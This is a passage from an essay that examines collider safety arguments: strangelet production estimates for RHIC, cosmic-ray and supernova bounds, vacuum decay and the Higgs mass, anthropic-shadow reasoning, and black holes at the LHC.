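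The remaining step is production, which the committee considered one of the least plausible in the scenario. Collisions between heavy nuclei reach temperatures above 100 MeV, while a strangelet, like a nucleus, would be a cold object held together by at most a few tens of MeV. The committee compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet also needs many baryons and many strange quarks in the same place, but collisions tend to produce them in different regions.

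Experimenters had looked for strangelets at two older machines, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS) at Brookhaven and the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) at CERN. They fired gold, lead and sulphur nuclei at heavy targets and looked for particles with unusually little charge for their mass. The detectors could register positive or negative particles that lived longer than 50 billionths of a second. By 1999 the AGS experiments had shown that fewer than one collision in 10⁹ makes such a particle, and the CERN experiments had set upper limits ranging from one in 10⁷ to one in 10⁹.

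The largest of these searches was E864 at the AGS. Armstrong and colleagues found no clear strangelet in its final results, which covered about 30 billion head-on collisions. One event, with a charge of −1 and a mass of about seven baryons, passed every test. The researchers knew of background processes that could imitate a strangelet, but they could not tell whether this event was background or a strangelet.

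The committee was right not to use these searches as direct proof of safety. RHIC's planned programme included 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so a limit of one strangelet in 10⁹ collisions would still have allowed up to 200 strangelets. To get a useful figure, the committee needed a model of how strangelets form.

### The production estimate

In the main model, coalescence, particles from a collision stick together if they leave it close to each other and at nearly the same velocity. Each extra particle makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor. Xu reports in *Production of Light (anti-)Nuclei with E864 at the AGS* that yields of light nuclei fell about fiftyfold for each added proton or neutron, a factor of 0.02 per baryon. This pattern held over ten orders of magnitude.

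Each strange quark makes a strangelet even less likely to form. *Production of ³ΛH and ⁴ΛH in Central 11.5 GeV/c Au + Pt* gives two possible reasons. Collisions produce fewer strange baryons than protons and neutrons, and strange baryons may also stick less easily. The RHIC committee used a factor of 0.2 per strange quark.

Its example is a strangelet with a mass number of 20 (20 baryons, so 60 quarks) and a charge of −1. An up quark has a charge of +⅔, and down and strange quarks have −⅓ each. If up and down quarks are equally common, the strangelet must have 19 of each and 22 strange quarks, a strangeness of 22. About one deuteron, which has two baryons, emerges from each collision. Starting from there, 18 baryons remain to be added:

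0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ (2.6 × 10⁻³¹) × (4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

The probability over 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, or 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision. *Search for positively charged strangelets and other related results with E864*, from the same experiment, uses a slightly different formula that starts from single protons. It gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision, so the starting point makes little difference.

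Other choices matter a great deal. The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

| Change | Per collision | Over 2 × 10¹¹ collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Strangeness factor 0.03, which some E864 data favour | 8 × 10⁻⁶⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| No strangeness penalty at all | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Baryon factor doubled to 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Baryon factor 1/300, as measured at the SPS | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
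| Mass number 10, charge −1, strangeness 12 | 1 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Mass number 6, charge −1, strangeness 8 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.08 |

For a strangelet of 20 baryons, no plausible error in the two factors makes production likely. The baryon factor would have to be nearly 0.8 instead of 0.02 for the risk to reach one in a million.

The estimate depends strongly on the strangelet's size. For six baryons it is 8%, and even with the harsher SPS factor it is about 6 in 100,000. The committee's figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ therefore depends on the separate claim that smaller strangelets fall apart. The long-lived candidates that Schaffner-Bielich and colleagues proposed are a useful test because they are smaller and more negatively charged than the committee's example. One with ten baryons and a charge of −5 would need 20 strange quarks, which gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ over the planned programme.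 That is still very small, but it is more than 10¹⁸ times the committee's figure.

The measurements behind the baryon factor also stop at mass number seven, so the estimate extends the trend by another 13 baryons. Comparison with a thermal model gives some idea of the uncertainty. Thermal models treat the collision as a hot gas in equilibrium and predict what comes out from its temperature and baryon density. For a strangelet with mass number 20, charge +2 and 16 strange quarks, Jaffe and colleagues quote a thermal calculation that gives about one in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions, while the coalescence factors give about one in 6 × 10⁴¹. The committee described the two models as closely related, yet their estimates here differ by a factor of about 10¹⁴. Both estimates are reassuringly low, but the exponent in 10⁻⁴⁶ is too uncertain to take literally.

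A third mechanism, strangeness distillation, would have made these calculations irrelevant. A collision creates a hot plasma of free quarks, which cools by giving off particles that carry away strange antiquarks. The strange quarks left behind may condense into a strangelet. Armstrong and colleagues cite predictions based on this mechanism as high as one strangelet in every 1,000 to 10,000 head-on collisions at the AGS. Their search ruled out rates that high for strangelets that live long enough to detect. The RHIC committee added that distillation needs a baryon-rich plasma that cools slowly from its surface, and the CERN data pointed to rapid expansion instead.

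The figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ therefore bounds the risk only if strangelets form by coalescence. If they do, the figure errs on the high side, because the committee assumed that every clump with the right ingredients would rearrange itself into a strangelet.

### When multiplying steps is legitimate

Jaffe and colleagues never put probabilities on the first three conditions. They wrote that a catastrophe would require "several independent, robust theoretical arguments to be wrong simultaneously". A reader may be tempted to supply the missing numbers and multiply. The correct rule is that the chance of all four conditions holding equals

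P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

The middle terms are easy to get wrong because the conditions may not be independent. Suppose a reviewer gives each of the first three conditions a chance of one in ten. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in a thousand. But if all three hold exactly when one unknown quantity takes a particular value, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer who assumed independence would then underestimate the chance by a factor of a hundred, even with every individual estimate correct.

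Strangelets come close to this case. Predictions about bulk stability, the survival of small lumps and the sign of the charge all come from much the same models, with the same few uncertain inputs. *Physics of Strange Matter*, a survey by researchers who expect negative strangelets, says their existence "depends crucially" on the bag constant, whose value for such matter is unknown. A lower bag constant would make both large and small lumps more stable, so the first two conditions would tend to hold or fail together.

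Dependence between the conditions can also strengthen the case for safety. The stronger gluon forces that would make strange matter negative would also tend to pull it apart, so meeting the third condition makes the first less likely. A very negative strangelet also needs more strange quarks, which makes it harder to produce. A reviewer has to trace these links through the physics, because multiplying four separate probability estimates misses both the links that lower the risk and those that raise it.

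The same problem affects the production estimate, which multiplies together 18 baryon factors. Each factor is the same measured number, so an error in it does not average out. Doubling that number multiplies the estimate by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000.

A list of steps can also be incomplete. Reviewers who leave out a necessary step merely overstate the danger, as the committee did on purpose when it ignored the ways in which growth might stop. But if they miss another route to the same disaster, a step they called necessary may not be. Ellis and colleagues give an example in a note. Kent had speculated that positive strangelets might also grow if something carried them from an accelerator into the Sun, where electrons no longer shield nuclei. No known mechanism would carry them there, and the LHC reviewers called this another layer of unlikely assumptions. Even so, in Kent's scenario negative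 charge is necessary only for strangelets that stay on Earth.

The method is strongest when one step fails by an enormous margin for reasons that do not depend on the other steps. Jaffe and colleagues said they trusted theoretical arguments from QCD only where the safety margin was many orders of magnitude. Production was the best candidate for such a step because its assessment rested partly on measured yields, and RHIC itself could test it.

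### What RHIC and the LHC found

RHIC's early data supported the committee's view of how particles form. According to Ellis and colleagues, a thermal model with a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees reproduced the relative numbers of the particles RHIC produced, including the rare omega, which has three strange quarks. The plasma expanded at about half the speed of light and fell apart within roughly 10⁻²³ seconds, far too quickly to cool slowly from its surface. The experiments also found no characteristic difference between how strange quarks and strange antiquarks were produced. The LHC reviewers concluded that distillation does not work in such collisions.

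They then applied the thermal model to the LHC, where each added baryon cuts the yield by a factor of about 300 because the collisions are hot and leave few surplus baryons in the central region. They put the chance of making even one ordinary nucleus of ten baryons this way at 10⁻¹³ over the LHC's entire programme of heavy-ion collisions. A strangelet of that size should be rarer still. This calculation is easier to defend than the one for RHIC because it does not need a separate strangeness factor, but like the RHIC calculation, it extends a trend well beyond the particles anyone had measured.

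In *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues searched directly for strangelets in 61 million head-on gold collisions recorded in 2004 by STAR, one of RHIC's large detectors. A strangelet would have so little charge for its mass that magnets would barely bend its path, so they looked almost straight along the beam, 18 metres from the collision point. Stray neutrons from broken nuclei also arrive there, but they spread out, whereas a strangelet would deposit all its energy around one spot. The team found no candidates and set upper limits on how often neutral strangelets are produced, between about 0.5 and 7 per million head-on collisions, depending on the mass.

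These limits are weaker than E864's, and both are nearly 40 orders of magnitude or more above the coalescence estimate. No experiment could check a figure like 10⁻⁴⁶ directly. But the searches can rule out mechanisms that would make strangelets fairly often, and the possibility of such mechanisms was the more serious gap in the 1999 argument. STAR's main advance was that it could detect strangelets that last only a tenth of a billionth of a second.

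The ALICE Collaboration (2015), in *Search for weakly decaying Λ̅n̅ and ΛΛ exotic bound states*, looked for much smaller objects at the LHC. It searched 19.3 million head-on lead collisions for two hypothetical particles made of two baryons each. One was the H, a six-quark particle that Jaffe had predicted decades before he served on the RHIC committee. The search found neither. If the particles have the expected lifetimes, the upper limits on their production are about 20 times below what the thermal model predicts, so they probably do not exist in that form. For an H that lives about 40 times longer than expected, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. These results support the view that the smallest strange lumps are unstable, but they provide little evidence about lumps of ten or twenty baryons.

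*Results from (anti-)(hyper-)nuclei production and searches for exotic bound states with ALICE* (2016) reports that the thermal model describes the yields of both nuclei and hypernuclei in lead collisions at the LHC. Some of these are very loosely bound, so hot collisions can produce fragile objects. The safety argument depends on how steeply their numbers fall with size, and the LHC data support that part of it.

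RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). It had run for 25 years, not the ten the committee assumed. The run-by-run record kept by Wolfram Fischer, who heads the laboratory's accelerator department, implies about 1.4 × 10¹² gold collisions at full energy, seven times the planned number. That raises the committee's estimate to about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴.

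The estimate also did not include some experiments that RHIC later ran. In 2021, for example, operators fired gold nuclei at a stationary gold target at a third of the AGS's beam energy, producing roughly 3 billion collisions. The committee had thought that strangelets, if they exist at all, would form most easily below AGS energies. There were too few collisions to change the estimate much, but a review of a planned programme does not automatically cover experiments run on the same machine twenty years later.

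## Using cosmic rays as evidence: the Moon, the stars and vacuum decay

The RHIC committee's figure for strangelets depended on a model of how particles stick together. Reviewers can bound a risk with much less modelling by counting the similar cosmic-ray collisions that have already happened without causing a disaster.

If there have been N such collisions, each with the same small probability p of starting a disaster, the chance that none of them did is about e^(−Np). This is tiny once p is much larger than 1/N, so an experiment with n collisions has a risk of at most about n/N. (For 95% confidence the bound would be 3n/N, but the physicists leave out the 3 because their other uncertainties are far larger.)

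The division is easy, but it is hard to decide which natural collisions are equivalent to the planned ones, and whether anybody would be around to notice if one had gone wrong. With vacuum decay, equivalence is fairly easy to judge, but nobody could survive to notice the result. Equivalence is harder to judge with strangelets, though people would be more likely to survive and notice.

### Vacuum decay and the past light cone

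Physicists think of empty space as a medium that could exist in several states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. If our state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough event might create a bubble of a lower-energy state. A small bubble would collapse, because forming its surface takes energy. A large enough bubble would release more energy from its volume than its surface required, and it would grow at close to the speed of light. The worry that a collider might create such a bubble goes back to a 1980 paper by Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia, according to *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). Two years after that paper, Wilczek, who later sat on the RHIC committee, and Michael Turner asked in *Nature* whether our vacuum is metastable.

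Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983, also in *Nature*, in "How stable is our vacuum?". They pointed out that a bubble formed anywhere in our past light cone would already have reached us. The past light cone is the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now, so the argument can count natural collisions across the visible universe and most of its history. The speed of the debris, a serious problem in other scenarios, does not matter here because a bubble expands at the speed of light whether or not the collision that made it was moving.

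Jaffe and colleagues updated the count for RHIC. They found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place in our past light cone with at least 100 GeV per proton or neutron, which is RHIC's energy. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts.) For RHIC's planned run, the bound is therefore

(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Hut and Rees's argument covers much higher energies for single protons. They concluded that even collisions above 10⁸ TeV, about seven million times the LHC's design energy, have happened often enough in nature to count as safe.

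RHIC collided gold, however, and gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues treated all nuclei with more than 70 protons as "gold" and put their abundance at about 10⁻⁵ of iron's. Their formula for the number of natural collisions is

N ≈ 10⁴⁷ × (abundance relative to iron)² × (56/A)²·⁷ × (100 GeV/E)³·⁴

where A is the mass number and E the energy per proton or neutron. The abundance enters squared because both nuclei have to be gold. At RHIC's energy the last factor is 1, and for gold, with A = 197, the mass factor is about 0.034. This gives

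N ≈ 10⁴⁷ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.034 ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁵

and a bound of about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The committee's own figure is 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which matches the formula only without the mass factor. The omission makes the bound look 30 times tighter than it is, though with this much room to spare it changes nothing. For lead nuclei at the LHC's design energy, and the same number of collisions, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁰.

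These figures for heavy nuclei are partly extrapolated. In 1999 nobody had directly measured cosmic-ray nuclei heavier than the iron group above 10 GeV per proton or neutron, so the committee assumed that their share stays the same at higher energies. Estimates of that share ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and the committee used the lower figure.

The RHIC committee needed cosmic-ray evidence most when assessing vacuum decay. It thought triggering such a decay would take a far higher energy density than RHIC could produce, but conceded that theory alone could not give "a compelling, unequivocal bound".

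### The Higgs mass and black holes as triggers

In 1999 nothing in known physics required our vacuum to be metastable. The discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN in 2012 made the idea much more credible. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, the stability of empty space depends on how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself at very high energies (its self-coupling). *Emergent Gauge Symmetries in Particle Physics and Cosmology*, a 2026 review, notes that a heavier top quark (the heaviest known particle) weakens this self-coupling, while a heavier Higgs strengthens it. If the self-coupling becomes negative, a state of lower energy than our vacuum exists.

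With the measured Higgs and top-quark masses, the Higgs self-coupling seems to become negative at around 10¹⁰ GeV, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026). Our vacuum would then be metastable, with an expected lifetime much longer than the age of the universe. But the measured masses are close to the values needed for full stability. *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) quotes a calculation in which stability requires a Higgs mass above 129.4 ± 1.8 GeV. The measured mass is about 125 GeV, which would rule out stability at 2.3 standard deviations. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* instead gives the condition as a top-quark mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, and the usual average of the measurements is within about one standard deviation of that limit. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that nobody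 can yet rule out stability. These results also assume that no undiscovered particles change the calculation at higher energies.

So a reviewer today should treat metastability as a real possibility, perhaps the more likely one. The LHC's design energy is still about 700,000 times lower than 10¹⁰ GeV, and Hut and Rees's count for protons extends to ten times that figure.

Black holes complicate this. From 2014 on, Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and co-authors argued that a black hole can seed a bubble of new vacuum, much as a speck of dust seeds a raindrop. Small black holes are very hot, and the heat might push a bubble over the barrier that normally stops it from growing. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026) describes one detailed analysis in which black holes of up to 10⁹ Planck masses, or about 20 kilograms, seemed as if they might destabilise the vacuum before they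 evaporated. If so, a collider that made microscopic black holes might trigger vacuum decay.

*False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers on the question, including "Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay" (2023). Much of the disagreement is about temperature. The alarming calculations in effect assume that the black hole's surroundings are as hot as the black hole itself, whereas real surroundings are usually much colder. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that a black hole formed by collapsing matter helps decay only weakly. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that fast-moving bubbles radiate away their energy soon after they form. However, *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at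 Finite Temperature* (2026) still finds that a black hole about as large as the bubble may make decay significantly easier.

A reviewer can assess a collider's safety without first knowing whether its collisions will make black holes. If collisions at some energy make black holes, cosmic rays have been making them too, and the evidence from natural collisions already reflects any effects those black holes had. The cosmic-ray argument is especially attractive because it covers mechanisms that nobody had thought of when Hut and Rees first made it.

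### Strangelets and the Moon

A strangelet would destroy one body at a time, so a reviewer has to ask which bodies cosmic rays would have destroyed by now. Jaffe and colleagues chose the Moon because it has no atmosphere. Cosmic rays reaching the Earth or Venus nearly always hit light nuclei in the air, which are poor material for making strange matter, while those reaching the Moon hit rock that contains a lot of iron.

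About 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per proton or neutron, roughly the energy of the AGS beam, strike the Moon every second. The committee used the lowest iron content from six Apollo landing sites, 1.2% of the atoms. That gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron–iron collisions a second, and about 10²⁸ over the Moon's five billion years.

If every dangerous strangelet had survived, the bound would be 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²⁸, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a strangelet from a lunar collision is usually moving fast, and it may shatter against other nuclei before it stops. For a strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1, the committee's formula for the chance of survival is

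exp[−350 × (γ − 1)]

where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 for an object at rest and grows with speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, about one strangelet in six survives. At half the speed of light, it is about three in 10²⁴. So nearly everything depends on how many strangelets leave the collision almost at rest relative to the Moon. Nobody knows this, so the committee tried four different distributions of speed. In the worst of them, a strangelet made on the Moon was about 300,000 times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. They rounded this up to a million.

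| Natural collisions taken as equivalent | Number on the Moon | Bound for RHIC's planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no bound) |

The bound ranges from two in a hundred billion to no bound at all, depending on which collisions a reviewer accepts as equivalent to the experiment's. Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at AGS energies and regarded iron as a reasonable stand-in for gold. Both judgements are sensible, but they come from the same theory of strangelets that the lunar evidence was meant to back up.

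Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had found a more basic loophole. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* they considered the possibility that strangelets form only at rest in the centre-of-mass frame, where the two nuclei approach with equal and opposite momentum. At RHIC this frame is stationary in the laboratory, so the strangelet would be too. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the frame moves with a Lorentz factor of about 100 and no strangelet would survive, so the Moon's continued existence would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

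Jaffe and colleagues called such a distribution of speeds "bizarre", since theory suggests that strangelets, if they form at all, should form mainly among the fast fragments of the nuclei. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, replied that the lunar bounds can fail even without this distribution. They fail just as completely if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets in significant numbers, because the Moon has too little gold to serve as a target.

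### Counting supernovae

To avoid the problem of speed, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz treated collisions between cosmic rays in space as a natural collider. On rare occasions, two cosmic rays of similar energy meet almost head-on. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly even if it formed at rest in the centre of mass. Interstellar gas would gradually stop it, and it would end up in the next star to form from that gas. There it would start to convert the star into strange matter, releasing about a hundred times the combined kinetic and light energy of a supernova.

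Their calculation uses p for the probability that one gold–gold collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet:

1. Suitable collisions between very heavy nuclei, over ten billion years, would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
3. A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. If they are converted over ten billion years, there would be 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p explosions a year.
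4. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. If strangelets cause at most half that number, or 0.0025 a year, p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions gives the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. This bound already assumes the worst about the speed of the strangelets and the need for heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that it would fall to about 10⁻²¹ if iron nuclei and lower energies were enough to produce strangelets.

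Dar, De Rújula and Heinz also allowed for a slow conversion, in which a star brightens over a very long time without exploding. A star might take a hundred times as long to convert as the Earth would, and in the most pessimistic case this weakens the bound a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

They summarized the main result as "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which is wrong. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe reaches 1 after 500 million years. As Kent pointed out, the result is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that period.

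The bound is also much weaker for the LHC. Cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises, and lead nuclei at the LHC have about 30 times the energy of gold at RHIC. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that this cuts the safety margin by a factor of 53,000. For a run with as many collisions as RHIC's, the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ becomes about one in a thousand. They recommended that anyone reviewing the LHC find a better limit or rely more on theory. The LHC's reviewers relied on the production data from RHIC.

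### Getting round both bounds

The supernova bound has its own weakness, because it assumes that a strangelet in space lasts for millions of years, until a star forms around it. A strangelet at RHIC needs to last only about 10⁻⁷ seconds to stop in the shielding and begin to grow. If strangelets decay between these two times, those made at RHIC could still start growing, even though those in space would vanish harmlessly. Kent added that a strangelet might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, which is most of what it would meet in space, or that the recoil from repeated decays might speed it up until it broke apart.

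The bound also depends heavily on the assumed breakup speed. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz assumed, by analogy with nuclei, that strangelets survive collisions below a tenth of the speed of light. The number of surviving strangelets varies with the cube of this speed, so if the true speed were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| If strangelets... | Bound from the Moon | Bound from supernovae |
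|---|---|---|
| form only at rest in the centre of mass | Fails | Holds |
| form only in gold–gold collisions | Fails | Holds |
| decay after 10⁻⁷ seconds but within about a million years | Holds | Fails |
| become harmless after absorbing hydrogen | Holds | Fails |

No single assumption in the table defeats both bounds. To escape both, a strangelet would need two convenient properties at once, such as forming only at rest and decaying after a thousandth of a second. Jaffe and colleagues considered even the decay loophole "highly contrived", because they expected such strangelets to decay before they could stop. That was perhaps too dismissive, given the 1979 prediction of much longer half-lives. They admitted that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory. They also argued, fairly, that the assumptions that defeat the bounds only remove a reason for thinking a dangerous strangelet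 unlikely and do nothing to make one more likely.

### What survival can prove

All these bounds start from the fact that no catastrophe has happened. But nobody could find a vacuum decay in their own past, because it would have killed them or prevented them from being born. The bias that arises when a disaster leaves nobody to record it is called an observation selection effect.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive would still be in a region that had escaped so far, and would see a long, quiet history. Hut and Rees's 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions may therefore be weak evidence. The same problem affects the LHC review, where Ellis and colleagues dismiss vacuum bubbles on the grounds that the universe still exists.

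Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy uses the date when the Earth formed. If regions of space seldom lasted long, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. To calculate the formation dates that observers should expect, Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between sterilisations. The time that intelligent life needs to evolve is unknown, but it cancels out of the calculation.

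If τ, the average time between sterilisations, were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. The corresponding limits are 1.6 billion years for 1% and 1.1 billion years for 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore set an upper limit of one sterilisation per billion years. Using the RHIC report's estimate that natural events outnumber those at accelerators by at least a thousand to one, they calculated an annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹².

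Kent objected to both halves of this argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. First, the factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if a catastrophe can also prevent a planet from forming later. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the rate of those dangers. Second, under the RHIC committee's most cautious assumptions, the ratio of natural to artificial events is only about ten to one, so the figure of 10⁻¹² does not follow. The first objection does not apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble does prevent later planets from forming. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

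### The anthropic shadow and its critics

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom drew a general warning from the selection effect. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes missing from history because no observer could look back on them. Their simplest example is a catastrophe with a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does. Out of every 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe and 5 have one that people survive. Observers therefore remain in 55 histories, and only 5 of those, or one in eleven, include a catastrophe. Observers who rely on this record may underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival falls to zero, this factor grows without limit. Vacuum decay is their prime example, and they wrote that Hut and Rees's argument "should provide us no comfort".

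Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that, for any given chance of catastrophe, survivors see fewer catastrophes than that chance would suggest. But Thomas argues that their survival is itself evidence that the chance is low, and that the two effects cancel. Thomas imagines a Martian who has followed the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, so nobody would object if the Martian took life's survival as evidence that fatal events are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason why being on the Earth should change the estimate.

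The usual analogy for the shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many the pond contains. Thomas answers that it matters where the net came from. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish.

Thomas then reworks Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, which took the existence of observers as given and used only the Earth's formation date as evidence. Counting survival as evidence too gives a limit on τ of at least 4.5 billion years at the same 5% level, nearly twice as strong as theirs, and the formation date then adds nothing.

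*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, by another critic, argues that both main theories of this kind of reasoning support Thomas's view. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should reason as if they were picked from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more people. Supporters of the two theories usually disagree about the chances of doomsday, so agreement here is some evidence for Thomas's view.

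Thomas seems to have the better case, because survival is something people learn about the world and there is no good reason to leave it out. But the case is not conclusive, because vacuum decay would kill the Martian as well, which makes the comparison harder to picture for the one disaster where it matters most. Thomas also concedes that part of the argument depends on a disputed choice about whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after they take into account who they are.

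The dispute over vacuum decay makes almost no difference to a reviewer who accepts either Thomas's argument or Tegmark and Bostrom's. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, so Thomas's limit allows an average of about three decays in our past, and Tegmark and Bostrom's allows five or six. Either limit raises the iron bound for RHIC from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to around 10⁻³⁵. A reviewer who rejects both arguments has no bound from nature and must rely on the theoretical reasons for thinking that no collider comes close to the necessary energy density.

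### Looking at other bodies

For every scenario except vacuum decay, a reviewer can avoid this dispute by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter. Planets around other stars have not collapsed either, since they still dim their star's light when they pass in front of it, and many stars have survived for more than ten billion years. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us at the same time as any light from it.

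The object must be far enough away for people to survive its destruction, and the Moon may not be. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz expected a runaway conversion to release several MeV for each proton or neutron. At 3 MeV, the Moon would release about 2 × 10³⁷ joules. The Earth would intercept roughly one part in 15,000 of that, which is still several times the energy needed to blow it apart. Even a small fraction of the intercepted energy would kill everyone. If the conversion were that fast, nobody could have seen a converted Moon, and its survival would be open to the same objection as the Earth's own. The supernova bound avoids this problem because astronomers can safely watch stars explode in other galaxies.

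This affects how much of the LHC review's evidence a sceptic has to give up. Ellis and colleagues calculate that cosmic-ray collisions have been equivalent to about a billion LHC programmes on the Sun and 10³¹ on all the stars in the visible universe. Only the Earth and the Sun, the cases they mention first, had to survive for us to be here. The other stars in the Milky Way alone account for about 10²⁰ of the programmes, so leaving out the Earth and the Sun removes almost none of the evidence.

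## Closing gaps in the evidence: black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

A star's survival is evidence of safety only if the star would have stopped whatever cosmic rays produced in it, and a black hole might have passed straight through. Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on this problem for *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), and the LHC safety review relies on their answer.

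### Gravity in extra dimensions

The RHIC committee had disposed of black holes in a few paragraphs. Jaffe and colleagues calculated the ratio

2GM ÷ Rc²

for a mass M squeezed into a region of size R, where G is Newton's constant of gravity and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. They supposed that 10⁴ GeV of collision energy all ended up within 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, and they gave the ratio as 10⁻²². This is a measure of how strong gravity is, not a probability. It also contains a slip, because those inputs give about 3 × 10⁻³³. The error overstates gravity by a factor of tens of billions, so it does the argument no harm.

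But the calculation assumes that gravity keeps its familiar form at distances far shorter than anyone has measured it. Some theories drop this assumption by adding small extra dimensions of space. Gravity spreads into them, so its pull rises much faster at short range. If spacetime has D dimensions (we experience four), the force varies as 1/r^(D−2) below a crossover distance and follows the usual inverse-square law beyond it.

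Gravity becomes strong at an energy called the Planck scale. This is normally about 10¹⁶ TeV, far beyond the reach of any collider, but extra dimensions could lower it to around 1 TeV. The LHC might then make many black holes. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, quotes a prediction of up to one per second.

### The case for evaporation

In 2003 Blaizot and colleagues argued that such black holes would be harmless because of Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off particles and shrink, and that the smallest ones shrink fastest. A black hole made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists broadly agree that the effect is real, but Ellis and colleagues concede that no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect it directly.

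Hawking's derivation also uses waves of such high frequency that the theory behind it should no longer apply. Later derivations avoid these waves and reach the same result. Giddings and Mangano quote the physicist William Unruh, whose earlier work had raised doubts, as concluding that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right."

A more general argument, which does not depend on Hawking's calculation, is that in quantum theory an object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved quantity that the quarks lacked, so it can turn back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano found these arguments very convincing, but still asked what would happen if they were wrong.

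### Fast black holes and slow ones

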